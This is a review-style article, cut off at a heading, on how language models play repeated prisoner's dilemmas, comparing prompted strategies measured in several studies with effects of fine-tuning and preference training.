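# Reciprocity in language-model agents: prompted behaviour compared with behaviour trained by reinforcement

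## Repeated dilemmas, reciprocal strategies and how language models are trained

Reciprocity, or conditional cooperation, means cooperating more with a partner who has cooperated than with one who has defected. Game theorists study it mostly through the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and researchers now have language models (the programs behind chatbots and software agents) play the same game. Prompted reciprocity is reciprocal play by a model that has only a written description of the game and no training on it. Trained reciprocity is reciprocal play that results from fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, on games with rewards or worked examples.

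### The dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, where in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Four letters stand for the payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being defected on. The game is a dilemma when T is above R, R above P and P above S. Most experiments use the values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give a player these points:

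| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | 3 | 0 |
| Player plays D | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect, each earns 1, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. Neither can do better by changing only their own move, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the one-round game. Many definitions also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The standard payoffs meet this condition because 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. Players who take turns average 2.5 a round, while players who always cooperate earn 3.

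Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile because a partner can respond to one round's move in the next. In theory, this no longer holds if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so rational players defect there. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that each round is followed by another with a fixed probability d, so a match lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the stopping probability, w = 1 − d.

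### Strategies that remember one round

A strategy specifies a move for every history the player might meet. The number of possible strategies grows so fast with the length of the game that theorists often work with memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and four (pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD) for the possible outcomes of the last round. The player's own move is written first, so pCD is the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and the partner defected.

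| Strategy | First move | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cooperate whatever happens |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copy the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q | Tit-for-tat, but forgive a defection with probability q |
| Grim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperate until a defection, then defect for good |
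| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat a move that earned T or R, change one that earned P or S |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Defect only after being exploited |

Tit-for-tat became famous after winning a round-robin tournament, held around 1980, for which Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs. It won again in his second tournament, whose entrants all knew the first result. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily predict it. But in the closest replication among the anniversary tournaments of 2004 and 2005, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. A strategy's score depends heavily on which other strategies are present, so winning a tournament is weak evidence of general merit.

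The remaining conditional strategies each change one or two entries of tit-for-tat's row. Grim needs to remember only the last round to keep defecting, because after its first defection its own last move is always D, and both entries for that case are zero. For the same reason, a grim player that defects by accident goes on defecting. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, found win-stay, lose-shift unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) named Forgiver in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, where they studied a version of the game in which the players take turns to move.

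After cooperating, every conditional strategy in the table treats a partner who cooperated better than one who defected. After defecting, the strategies differ. Tit-for-tat cooperates only if its partner cooperated, grim defects in either case, and Forgiver cooperates in either case. Win-stay, lose-shift reverses reciprocity by defecting against a partner who cooperated and cooperating with one who defected. These differences can't be seen in an overall cooperation rate, or in a rate of cooperation after the partner defects that ignores the player's own previous move.

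### When cooperating with tit-for-tat pays

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and another round follows with probability d. Tit-for-tat depends only on the last move made against it, so the player only ever faces two situations, one where the partner is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. At least one best reply always makes the same move in the same situation. Because tit-for-tat cooperates first, replies of this kind can produce only three sequences of play. The expected total payoff of each sequence is the sum of its payoffs, with each round weighted by the probability that the match reaches it.

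| Course of play | Payoffs in order | Expected total | Steady cooperation does at least as well when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cooperation | R, R, R, … | R/(1 − d) | |
| Permanent defection | T, P, P, … | T + dP/(1 − d) | d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) |
| Alternating D and C | T, S, T, S, … | (T + dS)/(1 − d²) | d ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) |

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 1/2 for permanent defection and 2/3 for alternation. Tit-for-tat therefore sustains cooperation only when d is at least 2/3, which means an average match of at least three rounds. When d is between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation earns more than permanent defection, but alternation earns more than either. At d = 0.6, the totals are 7.5 for cooperation, 6.5 for permanent defection and about 7.8 for alternation.

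The less a strategy forgives, the lower the d it needs to sustain cooperation with a selfish partner. Against grim, a player who alternates gets the temptation payoff only once, so a d of 1/2 is enough. Against Forgiver or win-stay, lose-shift, a player who always defects collects T, P, T, P and so on, because both strategies return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. This earns more than steady cooperation when 5 + d exceeds 3 + 3d, which holds for every d below 1. Forgiver therefore stops being a Nash equilibrium as soon as the game has any chance of ending, as Pal and colleagues note.

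### How a language model plays

A model plays by completing text. Pal and colleagues wrote a prompt that describes an interaction with another agent over several rounds. They labelled the moves L and R to avoid the game's usual wording. The prompt lists the points for each combination of moves, reports what both sides did in the previous round, and requests a single letter. The model keeps nothing between requests, so its only record of the match is the visible history, the past rounds included in the prompt. In a live match, the experimenter's program reads the letter, adds the finished round to the prompt and sends the prompt again.

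An experimenter can also measure a model's strategy without running a match. Pal and colleagues asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. They asked about each of these five situations fifty times, because a model samples its words from a probability distribution and its answers can vary even at settings meant to suppress variation. The share of cooperative answers in each situation gives the five probabilities of a memory-one strategy. If the model sees two previous rounds, there are 21 situations. The method covers situations that a match between two cooperative models would never reach, and researchers can use the results to calculate how the strategy would fare against any opponent. The five probabilities describe the model's play completely when the prompt shows one round, but when it shows a whole match they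 are averages over many histories, and the model may respond differently to two matches that both ended in mutual defection.

### How developers train a model

Training sets the numerical weights that a language model uses to turn a prompt into probabilities for the next word. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next word better. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Its responses to a dilemma derive from what people have written, including the published literature on these strategies. Instruction tuning continues the next-word training on a much smaller set of requests and good answers, so that the model responds to a request rather than extending it, as a base model might. In the next stage, preference training, people compare answers and developers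 adjust the model towards the kind that people rate higher, often with the help of a reward model, a second network that predicts the ratings. The raters mostly judge how helpful, honest or harmless an answer is, not how many points it earns in a game.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a rule or a reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Many developers use it for preference training and to produce reasoning-trained models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and are rewarded mainly on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. A researcher who wants to train reciprocity directly can instead base the reward on game payoffs or a moral rule. If the reward covers only the current round's payoff, defection scores higher than cooperation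 against every partner, as in the one-round game. Payoff alone can teach reciprocity only when the reward includes payoffs from later rounds.

Reciprocity in a prompted model has to come from the pretraining text, the example answers, the raters' preferences or reinforcement on other tasks. However, companies rarely publish everything they train on, so researchers can only assume that commercial models were not trained on games.

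### Three tests of a reciprocal player

A consistent player keeps the same strategy when nothing relevant has changed and adjusts it in the right direction when something has. Renaming the moves, or paying in dollars instead of points, should make no difference. A player should tolerate defection less when the expected match is shorter or the cost of cooperating is higher. The thresholds above make these expectations precise. Pal and colleagues tried stopping probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and only the last puts d, at 0.5, below the 2/3 that tit-for-tat requires. In another series they set R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, where x is the cost of cooperating. Both thresholds then equal x/10, so cooperation with tit-for-tat at x = 9 requires a 90% chance of another round. The effects of their added instructions, such as "Think about winning", are harder to interpret, since a model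 that defects more after such an instruction may only be following it.

Recovery is a strategy's return to cooperation after a mistake, which can be a tremble or a misperception. In a tremble, a player makes the opposite move to the one intended, and both players see it. In a misperception, the player moves as intended, but the partner sees or records something else. One tremble between two tit-for-tat players makes them take turns defecting in retaliation until another mistake interrupts the cycle. In *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, Murase and Baek (2020) define a strict standard called efficiency, which requires that the probability of two copies of a strategy ending up in mutual cooperation approaches one as trembles become very rare.

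Exploitability includes both the partner's gain from defecting and the player's loss. The simplest test is a partner who always defects. In the long run, that partner earns 5 a round against an unconditional cooperator, who earns nothing. Against tit-for-tat or grim, both sides earn 1, because these strategies cooperate with the defector only once. Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift cooperate every other round, so they average 0.5 and the defector averages 3.

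Recovering from accidental defections conflicts with resisting exploitation because a player cannot tell whether the other defected by accident or on purpose. In generous tit-for-tat, a player forgives a defection with probability q. Two such players need 1/q rounds on average to recover from one accidental defection. Against an opponent who always defects, the forgiving player averages 1 − q points a round and the defector averages 1 + 4q. Raising q from 1/4 to 1/2 cuts the average recovery from four rounds to two, but it also raises the defector's average from 2 points to 3, the same as each player gets from mutual cooperation.

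A less generous reciprocator can also outscore its opponent. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives an example in which one player cooperates with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.3 after defection, while the other does so with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. The more generous player averages 1.94 points and the other 2.57. The example does not isolate the effect of forgiveness, because the players also respond differently to cooperation. If both cooperate with probability 0.9 after cooperation and differ only in their response to defection, the chapter's formula gives averages of 2.47 and 2.66. The more forgiving player still scores lower, but most of the original gap came from the second player's more frequent defection after cooperation.

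Zagorsky and colleagues measured both effects in their turn-taking game, with occasional errors. Two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each over a match, compared with 104.5 each for two tit-for-tat players, but an unconditional defector earned 148.4 against Forgiver and only 24.8 against tit-for-tat. These totals do not apply when both sides move at once, and neither does Forgiver's ability to restore cooperation after an error. In that game, one error leads two Forgivers that follow the table above into the same alternating defections as two tit-for-tat players.

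A longer memory eases the conflict. Murase and Baek describe a strategy that looks back two rounds and normally plays tit-for-tat, but changes its behaviour for a while after it departs from tit-for-tat by mistake. When one of two such players makes a mistake, both defect once, then the player at fault cooperates while the other defects, and then cooperation resumes. In the long run, no opponent earns more than this strategy does. It works because the player can tell its own mistakes from its partner's. To do so, it must be able to see at least the last two rounds, and both players must usually see the moves correctly.

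### What self-play leaves open

Experimenters often have a model play against copies of itself (self-play), but steady cooperation in such a match is weak evidence of reciprocity. Every strategy in the table except always defect opens with C and has a pCC of 1, so two copies of any of them cooperate in every round. A reciprocator differs from an unconditional cooperator only in the other three probabilities, which are never used. Murase and Baek point out that a tit-for-tat player cannot distinguish an unconditional cooperator from another tit-for-tat player either.

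Steady defection is ambiguous in the same way. Two copies of a tit-for-tat variant that opens with D will defect against each other for the whole match, as two unconditional defectors would. But either copy would have cooperated with a partner that cooperated first.

An experimenter has to introduce a different move to separate these cases. They can pair the model with a program that defects on schedule, flip one of its moves mid-match, or present it with hypothetical outcomes one at a time. Pal and colleagues build the distinction into their definition of a "partner" strategy, which must cooperate fully with a copy of itself and prevent any opponent from earning more against it than the copy does. Always cooperating meets the first condition but fails the second, because a defector earns 5 points a round against it while a copy earns 3.

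## How prompted models play repeated dilemmas

### Early experiments with GPT and Llama models

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for forgiveness by pairing it with a program that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of a ten-round match. After the defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Its prompt gave the payoffs in words, labelled the moves F and J, and listed every earlier round. The researchers also changed the labels, the order of the options and the unit of payment (points, dollars or coins), and the result was the same.

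This looks like grim, but defection also earned the most points in that match because the program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when the researchers described the program's behaviour in advance, but started cooperating again in round three when they mentioned instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. GPT-4 returned to cooperation after a defection only when the prompt suggested an innocent explanation.

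Other models of the period were much more lenient. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran a hundred matches of a hundred rounds in each setting. The prompt included only the most recent rounds, because Llama 2 drifted back to cooperating with an unconditional defector when given the whole match history. The models answered most types of question about the payoffs and past moves with 80% to 100% accuracy.

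Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and they were especially forgiving and slow to retaliate when the partner defected in less than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 played more like people, exploiting any partner that did not always cooperate. According to Fontana and colleagues, the strategies that do best against a wide variety of opponents are, like tit-for-tat, nice (never first to defect), forgiving and retaliatory. By that standard, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 retaliated too little, and Llama 3 was too ready to exploit a partner that mostly cooperated.

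Because the partners play at random, their next move never depends on what the model does, so a player who wants the most points should always defect, even against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time. The experiment therefore measures how much defection a model tolerates, but it can't show whether the model's retaliation would discourage a selfish partner or whether its forgiveness would lead one to cooperate again.

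### The strategies of five later models

Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a move in each of the five situations that define a memory-one strategy. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The basic prompt used the standard payoffs and said only that the interaction would last "several rounds". These are the numbers of cooperative answers out of fifty:

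| Model | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Between grim and win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

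All five models reciprocated after rounds in which they had cooperated. They differed mainly after their own defections, which would never occur in a match where both sides cooperate from the start. The strategy names given to the models are approximate. Pal and colleagues describe Gemini as a random variant of win-stay, lose-shift, but it cooperated after 42% of mutual defections, which is slightly closer to grim's 0% than to the 100% of standard win-stay, lose-shift. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at the same rate regardless of its own last move, whereas Llama forgave 26% of defections after cooperating and 56% after defecting.

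Pal and colleagues also ran a version of the prompt with a single round and no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 answers, and Gemini in 42. Their cooperation in the repeated game was therefore a response to repetition. Llama cooperated in all 50, so its opening cooperation in the repeated game needs another explanation. Llama may favour the letter L, which always stood for cooperation in these prompts, but that cannot fully explain the result because it often answered R in other situations.

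### Why Forgiver is only sometimes an equilibrium

Claude's strategy, Forgiver, defects only in the round after a one-sided defection against it, and it always cooperates in the round after that. An opponent who earns 5 by defecting can therefore get at most 1 in the next round, for a total of no more than 6, the same as two rounds of mutual cooperation. An unconditional defector collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3 in an endless game, and no opponent can do better. A copy of Forgiver also averages 3, so neither player gains by switching to another strategy, and two Forgivers are in a Nash equilibrium.

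If the match may stop early, defecting scores more than cooperating, because the defector gets 5 points first and the match may end before the round in which it gets 1. The gain is very small in long matches. At a stopping probability of 0.01, the defector scores about 3.01 points per expected round instead of 3, but at 0.5 it scores about 3.67.

Pal and colleagues drew a million memory-one strategies at random to measure how easily an opponent could find such a gain. When Claude's prompt gave a stopping probability of 0.01, 2% of them earned more against Claude's strategy than that strategy would earn against itself. The share rose to 50% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.5. By the same test, all five strategies from the basic prompt were equilibria in the endless game, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama remained equilibria at a stopping probability of 0.01.

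### Shorter matches and costlier cooperation

Claude played Forgiver at all four stopping probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.5. Llama switched to grim when the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, and played it almost without exception whatever its value. Even at 0.01, where a match lasts a hundred rounds on average, Llama stopped forgiving one-sided defections altogether.

GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less as matches became shorter, as expected. GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting a partner fell from 43 of 50 answers at 0.01 to 9 at 0.5, and its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 50 to 32. Pal and colleagues print two conflicting sets of figures for Gemini and GPT-4o, but in both sets Gemini's rate of opening with cooperation falls from 98% to below half. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection rises and falls without a clear trend in either set.

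GPT-5 and Gemini responded sensibly to the stopping probability, but neither produced an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values. Llama produced one at all four without adapting, because it played grim trigger, which requires d to be at least 1/2, and d never fell below that. Llama would therefore rank first if scored only on equilibrium play, but near the bottom if scored only on adaptation.

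Pal and colleagues report that the 2025 published version of Akata and colleagues' study found that the earlier GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a very small chance of termination. None of the five later models reacted this strongly.

In the other series of prompts, Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating, x, from 0 to 10 points, while mutual cooperation always paid 10. GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift to grim when x was only 2. Gemini changed similarly but more gradually, and by x = 9 it opened with cooperation in just 5 of 50 answers. GPT-5 gradually cooperated less often after its own defections, whether the other player had cooperated or defected. Llama's forgiveness after a one-sided defection rose and fell irregularly, with 43 cooperative answers at x = 1, 13 at x = 2, 30 at x = 3 and 5 at x = 5.

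Claude kept playing Forgiver until x = 9. With these payoffs, a defector gets 10 + 2x points from each pair of rounds against Forgiver and a cooperator gets 20, so Forgiver is an equilibrium in the endless game only up to x = 5. At x = 9, an unconditional defector would average 14 points a round against Claude, and Claude would average 4.5, so a strategy that is reasonable in one dilemma can be very exploitable in another.

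### A known last round and a second round of history

Pal and colleagues also had the models play live matches, one for each of the fifteen pairings, including each model with itself. When the prompt said that the interaction would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 in every match cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. The other four models cooperated in all ten rounds, although defecting in the last would have earned them extra points and could not have been punished. Because no model defected before the last round, these matches did not test retaliation or forgiveness.

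In another experiment, the prompt reported the last two rounds instead of one, and some strategies changed considerably. When shown only the last round, Claude had always cooperated after exploiting a partner. When shown two, it kept defecting unless that partner had exploited it one round earlier. Llama forgave a one-sided defection unless it was the second in a row, cooperating in all 50 answers in some cases and 38 in another. GPT-5 almost never cooperated after such a defection unless it had exploited the partner in the round before. In that case it cooperated in 46 of 50 answers, as if it accepted the partner's defection as fair retaliation. GPT-4o played close to grim throughout.

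The names in the table above therefore describe how a model answers one particular prompt, and the model may play differently in a match with a longer visible history.

### One added sentence

The strategies changed most when Pal and colleagues added a single sentence of instruction to the prompt:

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
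| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim |
| "Think about winning." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim | Grim |
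| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim | Grim | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver or always cooperate | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

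Each entry is the named strategy closest to the model's behaviour. A ninth sentence asked the models to maximise their points while keeping the other player's welfare in mind, and in every case it produced Forgiver or a more generous strategy.

Much of this behaviour is obedience, since a model that defects after an instruction to exploit its partner is doing what the user asked. The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" is more revealing because it adds very little to the basic prompt, which already defined the reward as the total number of points. Yet with it, Claude and GPT-4o went from always cooperating in the first round to never doing so, and Gemini went from 41 times out of 50 to none. Defecting also scored poorly. When Pal and colleagues calculated how the five resulting strategies would do against one another and against copies of themselves, the three defecting models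 averaged 1.4 points a round, and Llama, playing grim, averaged 1.8. With the basic prompt, every model had averaged at least 2.9.

The cooperative instructions made some models easy to exploit. When Claude and GPT-4o were asked not to exploit their partner, they also stopped retaliating when the partner exploited them, which the instruction did not require. Four of the models told to be saints also stopped retaliating. Llama was told to be a saint too, but it still defected in all fifty answers after its partner alone had defected.

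An assigned role can have a similar effect. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Phelps and Russell, who gave GPT-3.5 fifteen different roles, such as a community organiser or a ruthless equities trader, and had it play against four fixed strategies. The model cooperated most in altruistic roles and least in competitive ones.

### Tournaments

Pal and colleagues calculated the results of round-robin tournaments between the five strategies, one for each of the fifteen versions of the dilemma that did not push the models towards competition or altruism. Claude won twelve of the fifteen when each strategy also played a copy of itself, and eleven when strategies played only each other. It finished in the top three every time, and Pal and colleagues conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models.

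Players rarely defected in that world. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 came first with 14.9793 points, the sum of its average payoffs per round in five matches, and Claude came second with 14.9792. Four of the strategies always cooperate with one another, so the only differences came from Gemini's occasional opening defection. Forgiver was good at restoring cooperation with willing partners, and few opponents tried to exploit it.

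Adding one unconditional defector to that field would change the ranking. Under the same payoffs and stopping probability, GPT-4o's grim strategy would average 0.99 points a round against the defector, while the strategies of Claude and GPT-5 would average 0.50. GPT-4o would rise from fourth place to first with about 15.8 points, Claude and GPT-5 would have about 15.5, and the defector would come last.

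A better test would use a broader range of opponents. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used 240 strategies from the research literature. They report that language models matched or outperformed the best of these strategies and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy mid-match. However, they do not name the models, and they told the models in the prompt that the game was an iterated prisoner's dilemma. They also contradict themselves about whether the models adapted faster or more slowly than people, a comparison based on ten human participants.

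Some of the figures also seem impossible. Singh and colleagues report an average payoff of 4.25 for the models against fixed strategies, and a cooperation rate of 81.4%. Under the study's payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37, even if the partner never defects. Unless the two figures cover different rounds, one of them is wrong, and the study is weak evidence of how well models do in tournaments.

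### Reciprocity across 25 models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. Ten games counted as cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and six others, such as games about contributing to a public good or sharing a limited resource. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the game's length and every earlier round.

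Affonso measured reciprocity with two rates. P(C|C) is how often a model cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and P(C|D) is how often it cooperates after its partner has defected. Both pool all ten cooperation games and all partners. These are the results for nine of the models, with Affonso's classification:

| Model | P(C\|C) | P(C\|D) | Archetype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
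| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

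A strict reciprocator cooperates more than 60% of the time after the other player cooperates, P(C|C), and less than 10% of the time after the other player defects, P(C|D). A grudge-holder meets the same conditions but has a P(C|D) below 3%, so GPT-4.1 should be in that group by Affonso's own definition. An unconditional defector has a P(C|C) below 20% and a P(C|D) below 10%. The moderate and weak groups lie in between, and an anti-reciprocator cooperates more after defection than after cooperation.

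The archetypes show whether a model responds to its partner, but they don't reliably identify its strategy. Affonso compares strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders to grim. However, tit-for-tat never cooperates right after its partner defects, so its P(C|D) is zero and the definitions would class it as a grudge-holder. Tit-for-tat and grim differ in what they do after defecting themselves, but the two rates that define the archetypes ignore the player's own last move.

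Overall cooperation rates are also hard to compare. The sixteen smaller models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs, with five trials of each combination, while the nine frontier models played only fixed programs, with one trial each. Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and Haiku 4.5 39.8%, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But Opus's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku's only 50%. If Opus cooperated at the same rates after a partner's cooperation and after a defection, but its partners cooperated only half the time, it would cooperate in about 49% of the rounds after the first, compared with 37% for Haiku. That removes most of the gap between them, although some of the partners' cooperation was a response to Opus's own.

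Cooperation rates differed widely between developers, but the differences did not persist across model generations. In OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although Nano is also a smaller class of model than Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3, but in the Pro models it fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1.

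Models also diverged in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 47.1% to 1.5%. Opus 4.6 went from 55.6% to 56.9%. Affonso interprets this as a sign that cooperation has become a goal in itself for models like Opus, but he acknowledges that they may instead fail to apply backward induction, which would produce the same choices.

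Pal and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 plays something like generous tit-for-tat, but in Affonso's games the same model was the only anti-reciprocator. Pal and colleagues used a setting that makes answers nearly constant, always labelled cooperation L, and showed one past round of one game. Affonso used a setting that allows more random variation, changed the letters between trials, showed the full history, and combined ten games, some with more than two players. Any of these differences could contribute to the conflict, and neither study isolates them. The conflict shows that a strategy measured with one prompt may not carry over to another.

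### Language and stakes

A consistent player's strategy should not change when the prompt is translated. It also should not change when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number, because the thresholds for sustaining cooperation depend only on ratios between payoff differences. In an experiment summarised by Pal and colleagues, Huynh and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and GPT-4o play ten-round matches in English and Vietnamese with payoffs of different sizes. The models' strategies depended strongly on the language of the prompt and also on the size of the payoffs.

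Huynh and colleagues identified the models' strategies with a classifier trained on sample matches to recognise only four: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. It would have given a model playing another strategy, such as grim or Forgiver, one of those four labels. The change in labels between languages is still a sign of inconsistency, but it can't establish exactly which strategies the models changed between.

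### How far imitation could explain the results

All these models learned from text that includes decades of research on the prisoner's dilemma. Neutral labels remove the name of the game, but a model could still recognise the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Axelrod used in his tournaments. It might then repeat a published strategy without working out what would score well in the current match.

The close match between the models' answers and named strategies is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Suppose a model opens with cooperation, continues after mutual cooperation and defects after a partner exploits it. It then has only to choose what to do after exploiting the partner and after mutual defection. If it always responds to each situation in the same way, the only possible strategies are grim, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver. A player who had never read any game theory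 but behaved sensibly in the first three situations would also play one of these four.

Insensitivity to the payoffs is better evidence. Claude gave the same answers at a cost of 1 and a cost of 9. At a cost of 10, mutual defection gives the same payoff as mutual cooperation, so there is no longer a dilemma. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation in all 50 answers, and Gemini did so in 46. Only GPT-5 mostly stopped cooperating. The three models that defected when told to maximise their points also gave the textbook answer for a single-round game, although this game had many rounds.

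Memorised strategies do not explain everything, however. GPT-5 and Gemini became gradually less cooperative as the cost rose, which they would not have done if they were repeating one fixed rule. Pal and colleagues included two-round histories partly because researchers have published much less about strategies with longer memories. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced equilibria that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves, although GPT-4o's was little more than grim with an extra round of history. GPT-5 also accepted retaliation after its own defection, which is harder to trace to a familiar rule but could still come from ordinary writing about fairness and making amends in the training text.

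The published literature alone can't explain why GPT-4o answered like grim and Claude like Forgiver, since both developers could draw on the same research. The difference may come from other parts of the pretraining text or from later stages of training. Affonso favours the later stages and points to differences between developers, but comparing finished commercial models can't separate the two explanations, because each developer changes both the pretraining text and the later training.

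## How pretrained, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model differ

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different stages of training. Checkpoints of one model share their pretraining, so differences in how they play should come from later training. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven open model families: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version further trained on preferences or rewards. The models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

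The third training stage differs between model families. OLMo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr and Tülu 3 were trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade were trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. DeepSeekMath was trained with reinforcement learning for mathematics, so its third checkpoint is labelled preference-trained but was not trained on preferences.

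The games include a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost to give points to the other two. Four others each offer one way to cooperate: contributing to a shared pool (public goods), limiting what one takes from a common resource, volunteering for a task that benefits everyone, and joining a project that needs enough participants (assurance). In the trust game, an investor depends on two trustees to return some of the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money, and the lower claimant gains a bonus at the other's expense. Liu, Du and colleagues report the traveler's dilemma separately because it has many possible moves, while the other six games have only two.

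Copies of the same checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds, with five runs in each of 84 payoff settings. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and included instructions to maximise long-run points and to write a short rationale before moving. It also listed either the last two or the last forty rounds.

### The memory curse

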